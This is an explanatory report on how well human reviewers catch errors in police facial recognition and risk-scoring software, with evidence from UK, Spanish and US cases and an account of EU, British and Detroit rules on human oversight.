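Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray, of the University of Essex, watched officers assess alerts at six of the Metropolitan Police's early trials of live facial recognition and published an independent report in 2019. Of the 42 alerts they analysed, officers judged 16 not credible and took no action. Officers accepted the other 26 and tried to stop the people concerned, but lost four in the crowd. Of the 22 people they stopped, 14 had been wrongly matched and 8 correctly matched.

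Nobody checked the identities of the people behind the 16 alerts that officers rejected. Even if all 16 alerts were wrong, the officers caught 16 of 30 errors, or 53%, excluding the four people who got away. At best, they did slightly better than the lenient reviewer in the earlier example. Wrong alerts were common in these trials, so rarity can't explain why officers missed them. Fussey and Murray describe a presumption in favour of intervening, meaning that officers tended to treat an alert as a reason to stop someone. The officers may also have thought that a brief identity check was an easy way to resolve a doubt. That is a fair point if the check is a polite conversation, but it is weaker considering that the person stopped did nothing to invite it.

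The software has improved greatly since 2019, and false alerts are now a tiny share of the total in London, but this does not show that reviewers have improved. In Western Australia's trial, comparing the images apparently stopped none of the nine false alerts. However, nine is a small number, and the comparison may have made officers more cautious when they approached people.

### How often Spanish police keep the score

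Spain's VioGén software calculates a domestic violence victim's risk of further abuse from questionnaire answers that a police officer enters. The risk level helps determine how much protection she gets. Officers can overrule the software, but they keep its risk level about 95% of the time, according to officials cited in *An Algorithm Told Police She Was Safe. Then Her Husband Killed Her*, a 2024 *New York Times* investigation by Adam Satariano and Roser Toll Pifarré.

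This figure doesn't prove that officers rubber-stamp the score, though critics often cite it as proof. If the score were right 95% of the time, a perfect reviewer would keep it 95% of the time. Judging the officers' reviews requires knowing whether the 5% of scores they changed were the ones the software had got wrong, which the figure doesn't show.

The same investigation reports a more troubling figure. In a judicial review of 98 killings of women, the system had scored 55 of the victims as being at negligible or low risk. Officers presumably had a chance to raise many of those scores. This figure is still hard to interpret, because a group that contains a large share of all cases will include many killings even if each woman in it faces a small risk. To judge the officers, one would need to know what the questionnaire left out that they could have seen at the time.

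In January 2025, Spain introduced VioGén 2, a new version of the system that removed the lowest risk category. A woman who reports abuse now gets at least the protection that goes with low risk. This reduces the harm from a score that is too low without relying on an officer to notice the error.

### Call workers who resisted faulty scores

The best field evidence in favour of human reviewers comes from child protection. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who answer calls about suspected child abuse decide whether to open an investigation. Since 2016, a program has shown them a risk score based on the family's public records. For a time, a technical fault made the program miscalculate some of its inputs, so staff saw scores that were too high or too low. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, compares the scores staff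 saw with the scores they should have seen.

The call workers were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Their decisions changed after the county introduced the program, so they were using it. Unlike volunteers in most face-matching experiments, they therefore seem to have come close to appropriate reliance, and they did so in real cases with real consequences.

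The most likely reason is that the workers had other information. They had heard the caller describe the child's situation and could look at the family's records themselves, so they could notice when a score did not fit. A reviewer who compares two photographs has almost no information that the software lacks. The finding is also a limited guide to policing because it comes from one agency, and although the workers resisted faulty scores more often than sound ones, they did not catch them all. But it is evidence against the idea that people inevitably defer to a computer's score.

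### When people and machines do better together

Allegheny fits a pattern found across many fields. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that had measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better on its own. The loss was about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is small but statistically significant, and it was concentrated in decision-making tasks.

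When people were more accurate than the AI, the two together tended to do better than either alone, but when the AI was more accurate, adding people tended to make the result worse. In one experiment on recognising birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. A plausible explanation is that people can tell when to overrule the machine only if they are good at the task themselves.

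In the experiments by Carragher and Hua, which came out too late for the analysis, the software was better than the volunteers at comparing faces, and the two together were less accurate than the software alone. This looks like the result for the hotel reviews. Specialist examiners are more promising partners because they are better than the volunteers at comparing faces to begin with. Carragher and colleagues note that earlier research also found large gains when a person and an algorithm judged the faces separately and their answers were combined afterwards. That arrangement keeps the software's answer from shifting the reviewer's criterion.

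This evidence does not justify leaving face matches to the software alone. Vaccaro and colleagues averaged results across many kinds of task, few of them like police work, and measured accuracy in ways that may not distinguish a missed suspect from a wrongful arrest. An arrest also depends on more than whether two faces match, and reviewers who only repeat the comparison are doing the task the software does best. The software may be better than a detective at comparing Alvi Choudhury's photograph with a burglar's, but only the detective could have asked him where he was on the day of the burglary.

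## What does meaningful human oversight require in practice?

Meaningful human oversight is supervision by someone who has the time, authority and motivation to prevent the harm a system might cause. For example, a detective might catch an error by asking a suspect where he was, but she needs time to ask, the authority to call off the arrest and a reason to do so. The police force has to provide most of these, because even a careful reviewer can do little with ten seconds per case and no power to intervene.

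### What a reviewer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight. They argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if they have causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

Causal power is the ability to change what the system does or what follows from it. It excludes what Sterz and colleagues call pseudo-options, such as a stop button that doesn't work. At Kenwood High School, the safety staff's power to cancel was close to a pseudo-option. They cancelled the alert about a crisp packet, but police still came and pointed guns at Taki Allen.

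Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose an action that would avert it. The magistrate who dealt with the warrant for Kimberlee Williams lacked this knowledge, because the detective's application did not mention the face search.

A reviewer has self-control if they can decide what to do and then do it. They can lose this ability through exhaustion, alcohol, or a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. London officers who check live alerts may have such a job, because the alerts are nearly always correct.

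Someone with fitting intentions wants to reduce the risk while giving due weight to other people's interests. Sterz and colleagues describe the conflict facing a manager who has to recruit the best candidates and also check the recruitment software for unfairness. A detective has a similar conflict when reviewing a match that would solve their own case.

On this account, anyone who has causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for the result. A reviewer who lacks these is a weak safeguard, and blaming that reviewer would be unfair. People in this position may sense what they lack. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a drone crash, than those who had one.

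Sterz and colleagues do not specify how much of each condition is enough, because that depends on the stakes. Someone who reviews parking fines needs less of each than someone whose approval sends armed officers to a school.

### What the whole pipeline needs

Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, assess the people and the machines together. Under their tracking condition, a system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. Under their tracing condition, it must always be possible to trace the outcome to at least one person who helps design or operate the system. That person must be able to understand what the system can do, and that others may rightly hold them responsible for what it does.

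Tracking concerns what would have happened if the facts had been different. The paper gives the example of software that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but had learned to look for snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Choudhury's arrest went wrong in a similar way. He had been in Southampton and offered to prove it, but police arrested him just as they would have if he had been in Milton Keynes. A force can test for this by giving two groups of officers case files that are identical except that only one includes a solid alibi. If both groups choose to arrest the man equally often, the process does not track alibis.

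To test tracing, a police force can pick an old arrest and ask who chose the threshold, who approved the match and who authorised the arrest. The force should be able to name each person, and each of them should be able to explain how often the system is wrong. Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven accept that a system can pass both tests and still serve a bad purpose if the people who control it have bad aims.

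### Five checks for a police force

The time a reviewer has for each case is the simplest thing to measure. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave computer scientists and psychologists 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 test answers, or just under 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. A police operator who spent five seconds on each of 200 candidates from a single face search would need nearly 17 minutes. If operators typically finish in three minutes, they can't be looking carefully at most of the candidates.

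Reviewers also need evidence that did not come from the machine. A force can count how many arrest files contain corroboration dated before the arrest, such as phone records or a witness who had not seen the match. A second officer's opinion of the same photographs should not qualify as corroboration.

A supervisor can test whether reviewers have the authority to stop an action by having one of them cancel a practice alert, then checking that everyone who might have acted on it received the cancellation. Such a drill at Kenwood High School might have shown that the principal had not received it.

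Officers who override the system need protection. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who must file a report after an override may let a wrong output stand because they fear being unable to explain the override. A force can remove that incentive by requiring officers to give short written reasons whether they accept or override an output. It can also check whether officers who reject matches do worse in appraisals that reward arrests.

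Finally, the suspect's account has to reach someone who can act on it. The force can measure how long it takes from when a person first offers an alibi to when someone with the case file and the power to end the case considers it. This took hours for Choudhury and up to 18 days for Chrisanna Elser. If the officers at Choudhury's door had been able to phone the investigating force, he might not have been put in a cell.

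### Two reviewers who each miss one error in five

A force that worries about missed errors may add a second reviewer. Take the earlier example of 1,000 matches, 40 of them wrong, and suppose each reviewer misses 20% of the errors. One reviewer working alone lets 8 wrong matches through. If police act only when both reviewers approve, the share of errors that gets past them is:

share missed by both = share the first misses × share of those that the second also misses

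If the reviewers' mistakes are independent, the second misses 20% of the errors that the first missed. Together they miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, or one or two of the 40 errors. If both follow the software's suggestion in the same cases, the second catches none of the errors that the first missed. Together they still miss 20%, or eight, and the force pays for a second reviewer without gaining any protection. If the second misses 60% of the errors that the first missed, they miss 0.2 × 0.6 = 12%, or about five.

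British face searches risk falling towards the bad end of this range, because the investigator sees two faces that the software and an operator have already judged to be alike. The Maryland volunteers in Howard and colleagues' experiment gave a human's label as much weight as a computer's. According to Liberty Investigates, Thames Valley Police concluded that Choudhury's arrest was not racial profiling because officers had assessed the images themselves. But the software had selected those images, so the officers' agreement with it was weaker evidence than an independent opinion would have been.

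In a blind second review, the reviewer does not know what the software or the first reviewer concluded. The force has to mix in pairs of faces that the software rejected, because otherwise the reviewer can guess that every pair is a reported match. In a weaker version, reviewers form their own view before they see the output. Sterz and colleagues report that this partly counters the tendency to follow the machine's answer, although people like the system less.

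Even blind reviewers will make some of the same mistakes, because some strangers look alike to everyone. Suppose 10 of the 40 errors involve close lookalikes, which each reviewer misses 65% of the time, and the other 30 are easy, with a miss rate of 5%. Each reviewer still misses 8 errors, but both would miss about four of the lookalikes and almost none of the easy errors, so 11% of the errors would get through instead of 4%.

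A second check is more likely to be independent if it uses different evidence. For example, whether a man's phone was in Southampton does not depend on how closely he resembles the burglar. A force that can afford only one more check should therefore usually spend the money on finding corroborating evidence rather than on having another person judge the resemblance.

Adding a second reviewer also increases the number of correct matches rejected. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 10% of the 960 correct matches, one reviewer rejects 96, and two working independently reject about 182 between them. The force therefore loses about 86 more good leads to prevent about six wrongful stops. It can recover many of those leads by investigating further when the reviewers disagree, instead of rejecting the match.

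### Planted errors and logged overrides

These calculations depend on miss rates, which a force can't learn from ordinary work because it sees too few errors. The Metropolitan Police recorded ten false live alerts in 2024–25, and at that rate it would need five years to collect 50. A force could instead plant false matches among the real ones, each pairing photographs of two different people. Airport security services do something similar when they add pictures of fake weapons to X-ray images of bags. The software must withdraw a planted match before anybody acts on it.

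If reviewers miss 10 of 50 planted errors, their true miss rate is probably between 11% and 33%. With 40 misses out of 200, the probable range narrows to between 15% and 26%. Showing both reviewers the same planted errors also shows how often they both miss the same one. The planted faces should be as alike as those the software confuses, since easier ones would make the reviewers' miss rate look too low.

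Planted errors may also train the people they test. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people who saw a system's errors during training became better at spotting them later. Planting errors regularly makes mismatches less rare, which might make officers less likely to overlook them, but a force would have to measure whether this works for its own officers.

A log of overrides shows what reviewers do with real cases. As with Spain's VioGén, supervisors can learn little from the number of overrides alone. A useful log records the reviewer's first opinion, the software's output, the final decision, the reasons for it and, if police later learn it, the correct answer. A supervisor can then separate overrides that corrected an error from those that introduced one. Planted cases are still necessary because police often never learn whether a match they rejected was right.

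### How British forces measure up

According to LBC, inspectors visited seven forces and the National Crime Agency in March and April 2026 and published their report on retrospective facial recognition that November. They found that experienced investigators generally understood the need for corroboration, but less experienced ones often understood it less well. Biometric Update adds that less experienced investigators are more likely to request searches. The investigators who rely most on the software may therefore be the least prepared to question it.

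Inspectors found only a few cases in which officers relied too heavily on a match and took inappropriate action. This is somewhat reassuring, but the inspectors also found that forces often lacked the information to judge how effectively they used the searches. Those forces would struggle to say how many errors their reviewers catch. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) reports that some users had also searched with blurred pictures or pictures of several people, which even a careful reviewer can do little with except refuse to use.

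The Home Office published a survey of 779 users of the Police National Database. Nearly two-thirds could not recall any training on facial recognition in the past year, according to Biometric Update. A match does not meet the legal requirement for evidence of identification, but about a third of respondents were wrong or unsure about this. Only 13% of eligible users responded, and some may have forgotten training they had received. But if keen users were more likely to answer, the survey may understate the problem.

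LBC gives the police chiefs' figures on how well the 43 forces in England and Wales complied with the rule that they audit 1% of their search records:

| Result | Forces |
|---|---|
| Audited the required number | 2 |
| Audited more than 1% | 10 |
| Had not appointed an auditor | 7 |
| Auditor could not access the database | 2 |
| Sent no return, or an incomplete one | 22 |

Only 12 forces demonstrably did what the rule requires. Even full compliance would reveal little in a small force. A force that makes 1,000 searches a year has to check ten records. If one search in 50 had a serious fault, there would be about an 82% chance that none of those ten records involved a faulty search. A force that makes 25,000 searches would check 250 records and almost certainly find at least one faulty search.

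The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, has audited five police forces. Winson, in *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*, reports that the ICO made 107 recommendations and that the forces accepted all of them at least in part. The ICO wanted clearer senior oversight, better training, staff who understood their responsibilities, and checks for accuracy and bias. Compliance was better for live facial recognition than for retrospective searches, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*. The number of recommendations is a poor measure of danger because some concerned best practice rather than breaches of the law.

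Essex Police, one of the forces the regulator audited, provides the best British example of causal power. It paused its live deployments before the audit because it had identified possible accuracy and bias risks, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). Stopping the whole system required a decision by the institution, because a reviewer can only stop individual arrests.

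Regulators also need access to information about how these systems perform. The ICO learned of the bias in the national database's software only in late November 2025, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). Police chiefs had told chief constables about the resulting change of threshold a year earlier. The ICO called this disappointing because it had been in regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies.

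Amanda Blakeman, who leads on the database for the National Police Chiefs' Council, told LBC that work to strengthen training, oversight and performance monitoring was already under way. The inspectors set deadlines in June and December 2027 for their 16 recommendations.

### Green's objection

A rule that requires human oversight may help keep a bad system in use. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies from around the world. He argues that most research shows that people cannot oversee algorithms in the way these policies require. Agencies usually adopt software because it outperforms their staff at some task, then ask the same staff to check it. The rule reassures the public without making the software safer, and it shifts the blame from the leaders who bought the system to the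 officer who used it.

Green's policing example is Detroit, where police wrongly arrested Robert Williams after a false face match. The police chief said that facial recognition had not failed and blamed "a horrible investigation." Green accepts that the detectives investigated badly. But the chief and the suppliers had chosen to use software with known weaknesses on Black faces in a city with a large Black population. The chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

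That figure matters, as the earlier example of a reviewer who misses 20% of errors and rejects 10% of correct matches shows. If 40 of 1,000 matches are wrong, fewer than 1% of the matches the reviewer approves are wrong, but if 960 are wrong, the share rises to 84%. A real reviewer would probably become more suspicious after so many errors, but would have to be extremely accurate to make such a system safe.

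Green also doubts that a target for overrides would help. Some official guidance says that if staff always agree with the software, that is a sign the decision is really automatic. But in several experiments, people's overrides did more harm than good. Green thinks leaders who expect staff to overrule the software often should improve it or stop using it.

In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) criticise the phrase "human in the loop", comparing it to greenwashing. They recommend asking what effect the human has on decisions and what evidence there is of that effect.

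### Proving that oversight works

Green would keep humans involved, but would require an agency to show in writing, before it adopts an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the decision and that people can oversee it. Developers would test this oversight first with ordinary people in a laboratory, then with the practitioners who would use the algorithm. The agency would keep monitoring overrides afterwards, including for racial disparities. The public or an elected body would have to approve the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has required city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology since 2018.

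British police can start using a technology before anyone has established whether it works. The College of Policing's *Retrospective facial recognition (RFR) to identify suspects of acquisitive crime* (2025) describes how Cheshire Constabulary uses face searches within its crime management system. The College records the practice as already implemented but labels it "untested", which leaves open whether it works.

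A trial before deployment can't include unanticipated cases, though testers can include unusual ones and see whether reviewers stop to ask questions. Officers may also take more care when they know that researchers are watching. Planted errors help with this, because they continue after the trial ends and officers don't know which cases contain them. Child-protection staff in Allegheny County resisted faulty scores, which suggests that Green's general pessimism goes too far when reviewers have information of their own. This supports testing each arrangement, and Green's proposal allows an agency to pass the test.

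Green also argues that effective oversight could make an unjust system harder to oppose. A perfect reviewer would remove false matches from a surveillance network but leave the surveillance in place. He is right that accuracy can't settle whether the surveillance is justified. But keeping reviewers ineffective so that the system is easier to oppose would harm people like Williams. It is better to decide separately whether police should have the power at all, and to require good reviewers wherever they have it.

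### What good oversight costs

Blind review may take less staff time than it sounds. Police make more than 300,000 retrospective searches a year, and before the threshold change in 2024 about 56% produced a potential match. If that share still holds, that is about 168,000 potential matches a year. At ten minutes each, a second review would take 28,000 hours, or about 18 full-time staff nationwide. Adding an equal number of rejected pairs, to keep the review blind, would bring the total to about 35 staff.

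Corroboration takes longer. Two hours of enquiries for each potential match would occupy about 210 full-time staff, though fewer would be needed because the reviewers would first rule out many of the matches. The Home Office already requires these enquiries before police act, so most of this staff time is needed to follow an existing rule. A force that doesn't have enough staff for the enquiries should run fewer searches.

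How long police can wait for more evidence depends on the case. An investigator who wants to arrest someone for a burglary last month can usually wait a day for phone records. An officer looking for a missing child may not be able to wait an hour, and a person who triggers a live alert may be out of sight within a minute. In urgent cases, a force can match the action to the evidence by letting officers approach and talk to the person after a quick check, while reserving handcuffs and drawn weapons for cases where there is more evidence than an alert.

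### When not to automate

Green suggests deciding how much to automate by asking how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the software is for that purpose. If the decision needs little discretion and the software is reliable, software can do most of the work. Measuring a car's speed is a good candidate. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the software is unreliable, people should decide without it. In mixed cases, Green would leave the decision to people unless good research shows that the software improves it.

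Police decisions often combine several tasks, some more suitable for automation than others. Searching 19 million photographs for possible matches needs little discretion, but deciding whether to arrest one of those people needs a great deal, so the case for automating the search does not extend to the arrest. A force should also keep software out of a decision if a human could learn the fact most likely to change it only after serious harm. By that standard, an unchecked weapon alert should not send armed officers to a school when someone could look at the picture first.

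Privacy International (2026), a campaign group, argues that the first question should always be whether police should deploy such technology at all, or could use less intrusive means. Green favours banning police facial recognition outright, even if its reviewers were effective. The alternatives also have drawbacks. HMICFRS notes that face searches have reduced the need for media appeals, which show a suspect's picture to far more people than a database search does. Witnesses who respond to an appeal can also name the wrong person. A fair comparison would weigh these older methods against the software with the oversight that a force will actually provide, which in most of England and Wales does not yet include a reliable audit.

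## What does the law require of the human in charge?

A law can require a human reviewer without requiring that reviewer to be competent. European and British law forbid police from making certain serious decisions by software alone, but leave much open about how carefully a person must check. The United States has no general rule of this kind. Some of its most detailed rules apply only to Detroit's police department, which accepted them to settle a lawsuit.

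### The European ban on decisions by software alone

The EU's Law Enforcement Directive (2016) governs how police in member states handle personal data. Its Article 11 requires countries to prohibit decisions based "solely on automated processing" if they have an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affect them. A country can make exceptions by law, but must provide safeguards that include the right to have a human intervene. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as the biometric template of a face, need further protection.

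Article 11 restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If an officer reviews a face match and then decides to make an arrest, police can say that the decision was not solely automated. The article does not specify how long the officer must look at the match or what other evidence she needs.

Article 11 gives people a right to human intervention when a computer alone is allowed to decide about them. The directive's preamble adds that they should be able to express their point of view. Oddly, a man whose match an officer approved in five seconds may have no right to human intervention under Article 11, because a human has already been involved.

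The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has narrowed a similar gap in the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. In *SCHUFA* (2023), it held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to grant a loan. By analogy, a face match that officers almost always follow might also count as an automated decision. The analogy is weaker if the officers look for other evidence before acting on the match.

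### Why the passenger-data judgment needed a human

The CJEU was more specific about reviewers in a case on air travel. Under the EU's Passenger Name Record Directive, airlines send booking details to a special unit in each country. The unit's software compares the details with police databases and with criteria meant to pick out possible terrorists and serious criminals. The directive already required a person to review every match individually, according to European Law Blog's *Repairing the EU Passenger Name Record Directive*. A Belgian human rights group challenged the scheme, and in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022) the CJEU upheld the directive but limited what countries could do under it.

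The court began by citing figures for 2018 and 2019 showing that human review found at least five out of six people flagged by the software to be false positives. It concluded that the suitability of the whole system essentially depended on this review working properly, according to Verfassungsblog (2023). Countries must therefore give reviewers clear and precise rules, and reviewers must keep records that allow others to check their work. Reviewers must look for discriminatory results as well as mistaken ones, and their conclusions take precedence over the software's.

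On this reasoning, the scheme's lawfulness depends partly on the reviewer. A government would find it harder to defend the scheme in court if it could not show that its reviewers catch errors.

The judges also ruled out self-learning systems. The directive requires "pre-determined" criteria, which excludes software that can change its criteria, or their weight, without human intervention or review. *A Directive altered beyond recognition* describes a second reason, which is that the opacity of AI might make it impossible to understand why a program produced a match. That would deprive the passenger of an effective remedy in court.

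It is unclear how far this ruling extends to other machine learning, and a second essay on Verfassungsblog calls the passage ambiguous. The first reason applies only to software that changes itself in use. Face-matching software usually learns from examples before its release and then stays fixed until the supplier updates it, so this reason would not exclude it. The second reason is more of a problem, because a fixed network can be just as hard to explain. But the court was interpreting a directive on passenger data, so reading the judgment as a general ban on AI in policing would be a stretch.

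### What the AI Act requires now, and from December 2027

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act (2024), which bans some uses of AI outright, has applied since February 2025. Police may use live facial recognition in public places only to find missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to locate suspects in listed serious crimes. Even then, national law must allow it, and a court or independent authority must authorise each use, although in an emergency police can start first and apply within 24 hours. Police may not make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on the system's output.

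Article 5 also prohibits using software to predict that someone will commit a crime if the prediction is based solely on profiling or personality traits. Police may still use software to support a human assessment that already rests on objective facts linked to a crime.

The EU has postponed the main duties concerning reviewers. Article 14, on human oversight, will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk systems police use, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. It was originally due to apply from August 2026, as was Article 26, which covers organisations that use these systems.

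Article 14 is mainly about design. It requires suppliers to build the system so that a reviewer can understand its limits, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, disregard a result and stop the system. Under Article 26, a police force must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The force must also keep the system's logs for at least six months and record each retrospective face search in the police file.

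Article 26 will require police to get approval from a court or other authority for some retrospective searches, either beforehand or within 48 hours. They will not need approval for the initial identification of a potential suspect based on objective facts directly linked to the offence, which would probably cover a search using a CCTV still of a robbery. In any retrospective search, as with live recognition, police may not base a decision with an adverse legal effect solely on the system's output.

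Article 14(5) contains the strictest rule about reviewers. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it, according to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 14*. The Act's preamble, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, says that one of the two can be the person who operates the system, and that the system's automatic logs can be a sufficient record. Two colleagues who have both seen the software's result could apparently meet the requirement, although they may well make the same mistake.

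Police may be exempt even from the two-person check, which does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. There is a reasonable case for some exemption, since an officer looking for a missing child at night may have no qualified colleague available. But the wording lets legislators exempt a type of police work in advance, instead of limiting the exemption to emergencies.

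*The European Union's AI Act* argues more broadly that the Act delegates critical tasks to AI suppliers without adequate oversight or effective redress. Article 14, for example, requires the supplier to make effective oversight possible but sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch.

### Bridges and the limits of a human safeguard

British law has no equivalent of the AI Act. The Home Office describes the legal basis for police facial recognition as a patchwork of common law, data protection law and human rights law. The leading judgment is *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, brought the case after South Wales Police used live facial recognition near him on a Cardiff shopping street and at a protest.

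The Court of Appeal ruled in his favour. The force's rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras, and its assessment of the privacy risks was deficient. It had also failed to take reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex, as its equality duty required.

To guard against false matches, the force required two people, including at least one police officer, to agree with the software before anyone was stopped. The court held that this was not enough to meet the equality duty. The judges pointed out that people make mistakes too, particularly when they identify others. A British force therefore cannot use human review as a reason not to test its software. But the judgment did not set a standard for how well the reviewers must perform.

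### Meaningful human involvement

Under the UK's earlier rules, police could not take a significant decision solely by automated means unless the law required or authorised it, according to the ICO's *Right not to be subject to automated decision-making*. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed this rule for significant decisions that involve no sensitive data. Police can now rely on software alone for these decisions if they tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

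For example, data protection law would not require a human to approve the fine for the father who was speeding to hospital, because a number plate and a speed are not sensitive data. But he would have to be able to reach a human afterwards. Police can withhold the safeguards for certain reasons, such as to avoid prejudicing an investigation, but a human must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable.

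Face matching is different because it uses biometric data. If software alone makes a significant decision based on such data, the decision still requires explicit consent or legal authority.

The 2025 Act treats a decision as solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling. The Act's wording is clearer than the EU directive's, because a person who merely signs off a result should not count. But the Act does not specify how much time, evidence or authority makes involvement meaningful, although ministers can make further regulations on this. An officer who questions the suspect and checks his answers would surely be meaningfully involved, but it is harder to say whether an operator who spends ten seconds comparing two photographs would be.

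The Act also removed the requirement for police to log why they consulted personal data, though they must still log who consulted it and when. EU law still requires the log to include a justification. Few dishonest officers would record their real reason, but auditors now have less information about why an honest officer ran a face search.

### The man whose brother was on the watchlist

On 23 February 2024, the Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition system flagged Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, near London Bridge. Thompson was not on the watchlist, but his brother was. Officers stopped Thompson, questioned him and asked him to prove his identity. When he declined to give his fingerprints, they threatened to arrest him.

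Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, challenged the force's policy in court. The judges dismissed their claim on 21 April 2026, according to the summary of the High Court of Justice's *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026). The central issue was whether the policy had the "quality of law" that human rights law requires. This standard means that people must be able to find the rules and foresee how police will apply them, and that the rules must protect against arbitrary decisions.

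The claimants argued that the policy in practice let police put cameras across much of London. They also thought it was too vague in allowing officers to consider "operational experience" when identifying crime hotspots. The judges read this phrase as the experience of the whole force, used alongside crime data and intelligence, and found this "a far cry from the 'hunch'" of an individual officer. The policy permits only three types of deployment: at hotspots for crime or missing people, for protective security, and where intelligence suggests that a wanted person will be present. It also sets criteria for watchlists and requires authorisation and a proportionality assessment. The judges distinguished it from the policy in Bridges on this basis.

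Thompson's encounter played little part in the result because the court considered only a policy that the force adopted in September 2024, more than six months after officers stopped him. The claimants did not argue that live facial recognition was unlawful in principle or that the policy was disproportionate, and they brought no separate claim under the equality duty. Oswald, Jorgensen and colleagues also stress how narrow the legal question was. The judgment therefore gives police tested rules for deciding where to put a camera, but little guidance on what to do when a man they stop says they are looking for his brother.

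Carlo said that she and Thompson planned to appeal, according to Local Government Lawyer's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police live facial recognition policy*.

### Britain's plan for a new law

The argument for new legislation continued after the High Court approved the policy. The Independent Reviewer of Terrorism and State Threat Legislation's *Response to Biometrics Consultation 2025/6* (2026) agreed that the present framework gives neither police nor the public enough confidence. Biometric Update's *UK plan to use LFR for immigration control tests limit of proportionality* reports that the government's consultation received 13,845 submissions, many of which asked for clear limits.

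On 4 November 2026, the government announced its response. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) promises a statutory framework with specific powers and obligations for police and other public bodies. A new independent body would take over and expand the work of existing regulators. It could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using a technology, though only in extreme cases, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). The law would require deployments to be proportionate and based on intelligence, and the software would need independent testing for bias. A legal code of practice would contain more detailed rules.

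The announcement sets no standard for the officer who checks a match. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan but asked what "meaningful oversight" would look like in practice and which duties Parliament would put in the statute itself. He asked these questions in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), published on 17 November, before the government had introduced the Police Reform Bill in Parliament.

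Big Brother Watch complains that codes of practice offer little legal accountability when police breach them. A code is easier to update when the technology changes, but the central duties would be more secure in statute. Gikay (2026) proposed that the new body also run a single complaints and redress service. Such a service could spare someone in Britain in Chrisanna Elser's position a week of phone calls to a police chief. The Home Office announced that the body would have powers over police forces but did not mention individual complaints.

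The planned framework covers police in England and Wales. Scotland has its own biometrics code, and its biometrics commissioner also wants legislation on live facial recognition, according to Biometric Update's *Police Scotland demonstrates live facial recognition as calls for legislation grow*.

### Detroit after Robert Williams

Detroit's rules are much more specific about what police must do with a match. The city's police wrongly arrested Robert Williams for shoplifting. In his lawsuit, he alleged that a detective had misled the magistrate by omitting facts from the warrant application. He also alleged that the city had no policy on facial recognition and had not trained its officers in the risks, according to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*. In June 2024 the city agreed to pay him $300,000 (White, 2024, *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting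 suspect*) and to change its procedures. The terms are attached to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024).

Detroit police may now run a face search only when they investigate robbery, sexual assault, aggravated assault, homicide or the most serious kind of home invasion, so they could not run one for a shoplifting like the one they blamed on Williams. They also may not use facial recognition on live or recorded video, though they can take a still from a video and run a search with it.

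If an examiner finds a possible match, a second examiner and a supervisor must confirm it and sign. The examiner then writes a report for the investigator. The report must show the original image and any changes the examiner made, and list anything that makes the result less reliable, such as poor light or a partly hidden face. It also gives the date of the matching photograph and the number of other photographs the database holds of the same person. If the database holds five photographs of a man and the search picked out only the oldest, the investigator should ask why it missed the other four.

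The report must include a warning that a match is not a positive identification, and that any result is false if the culprit's photograph is not in the database. An investigator who asks for an arrest warrant must attach the report so that the judge learns of the face search. The magistrate in Kimberlee Williams's case did not learn of the search in that case.

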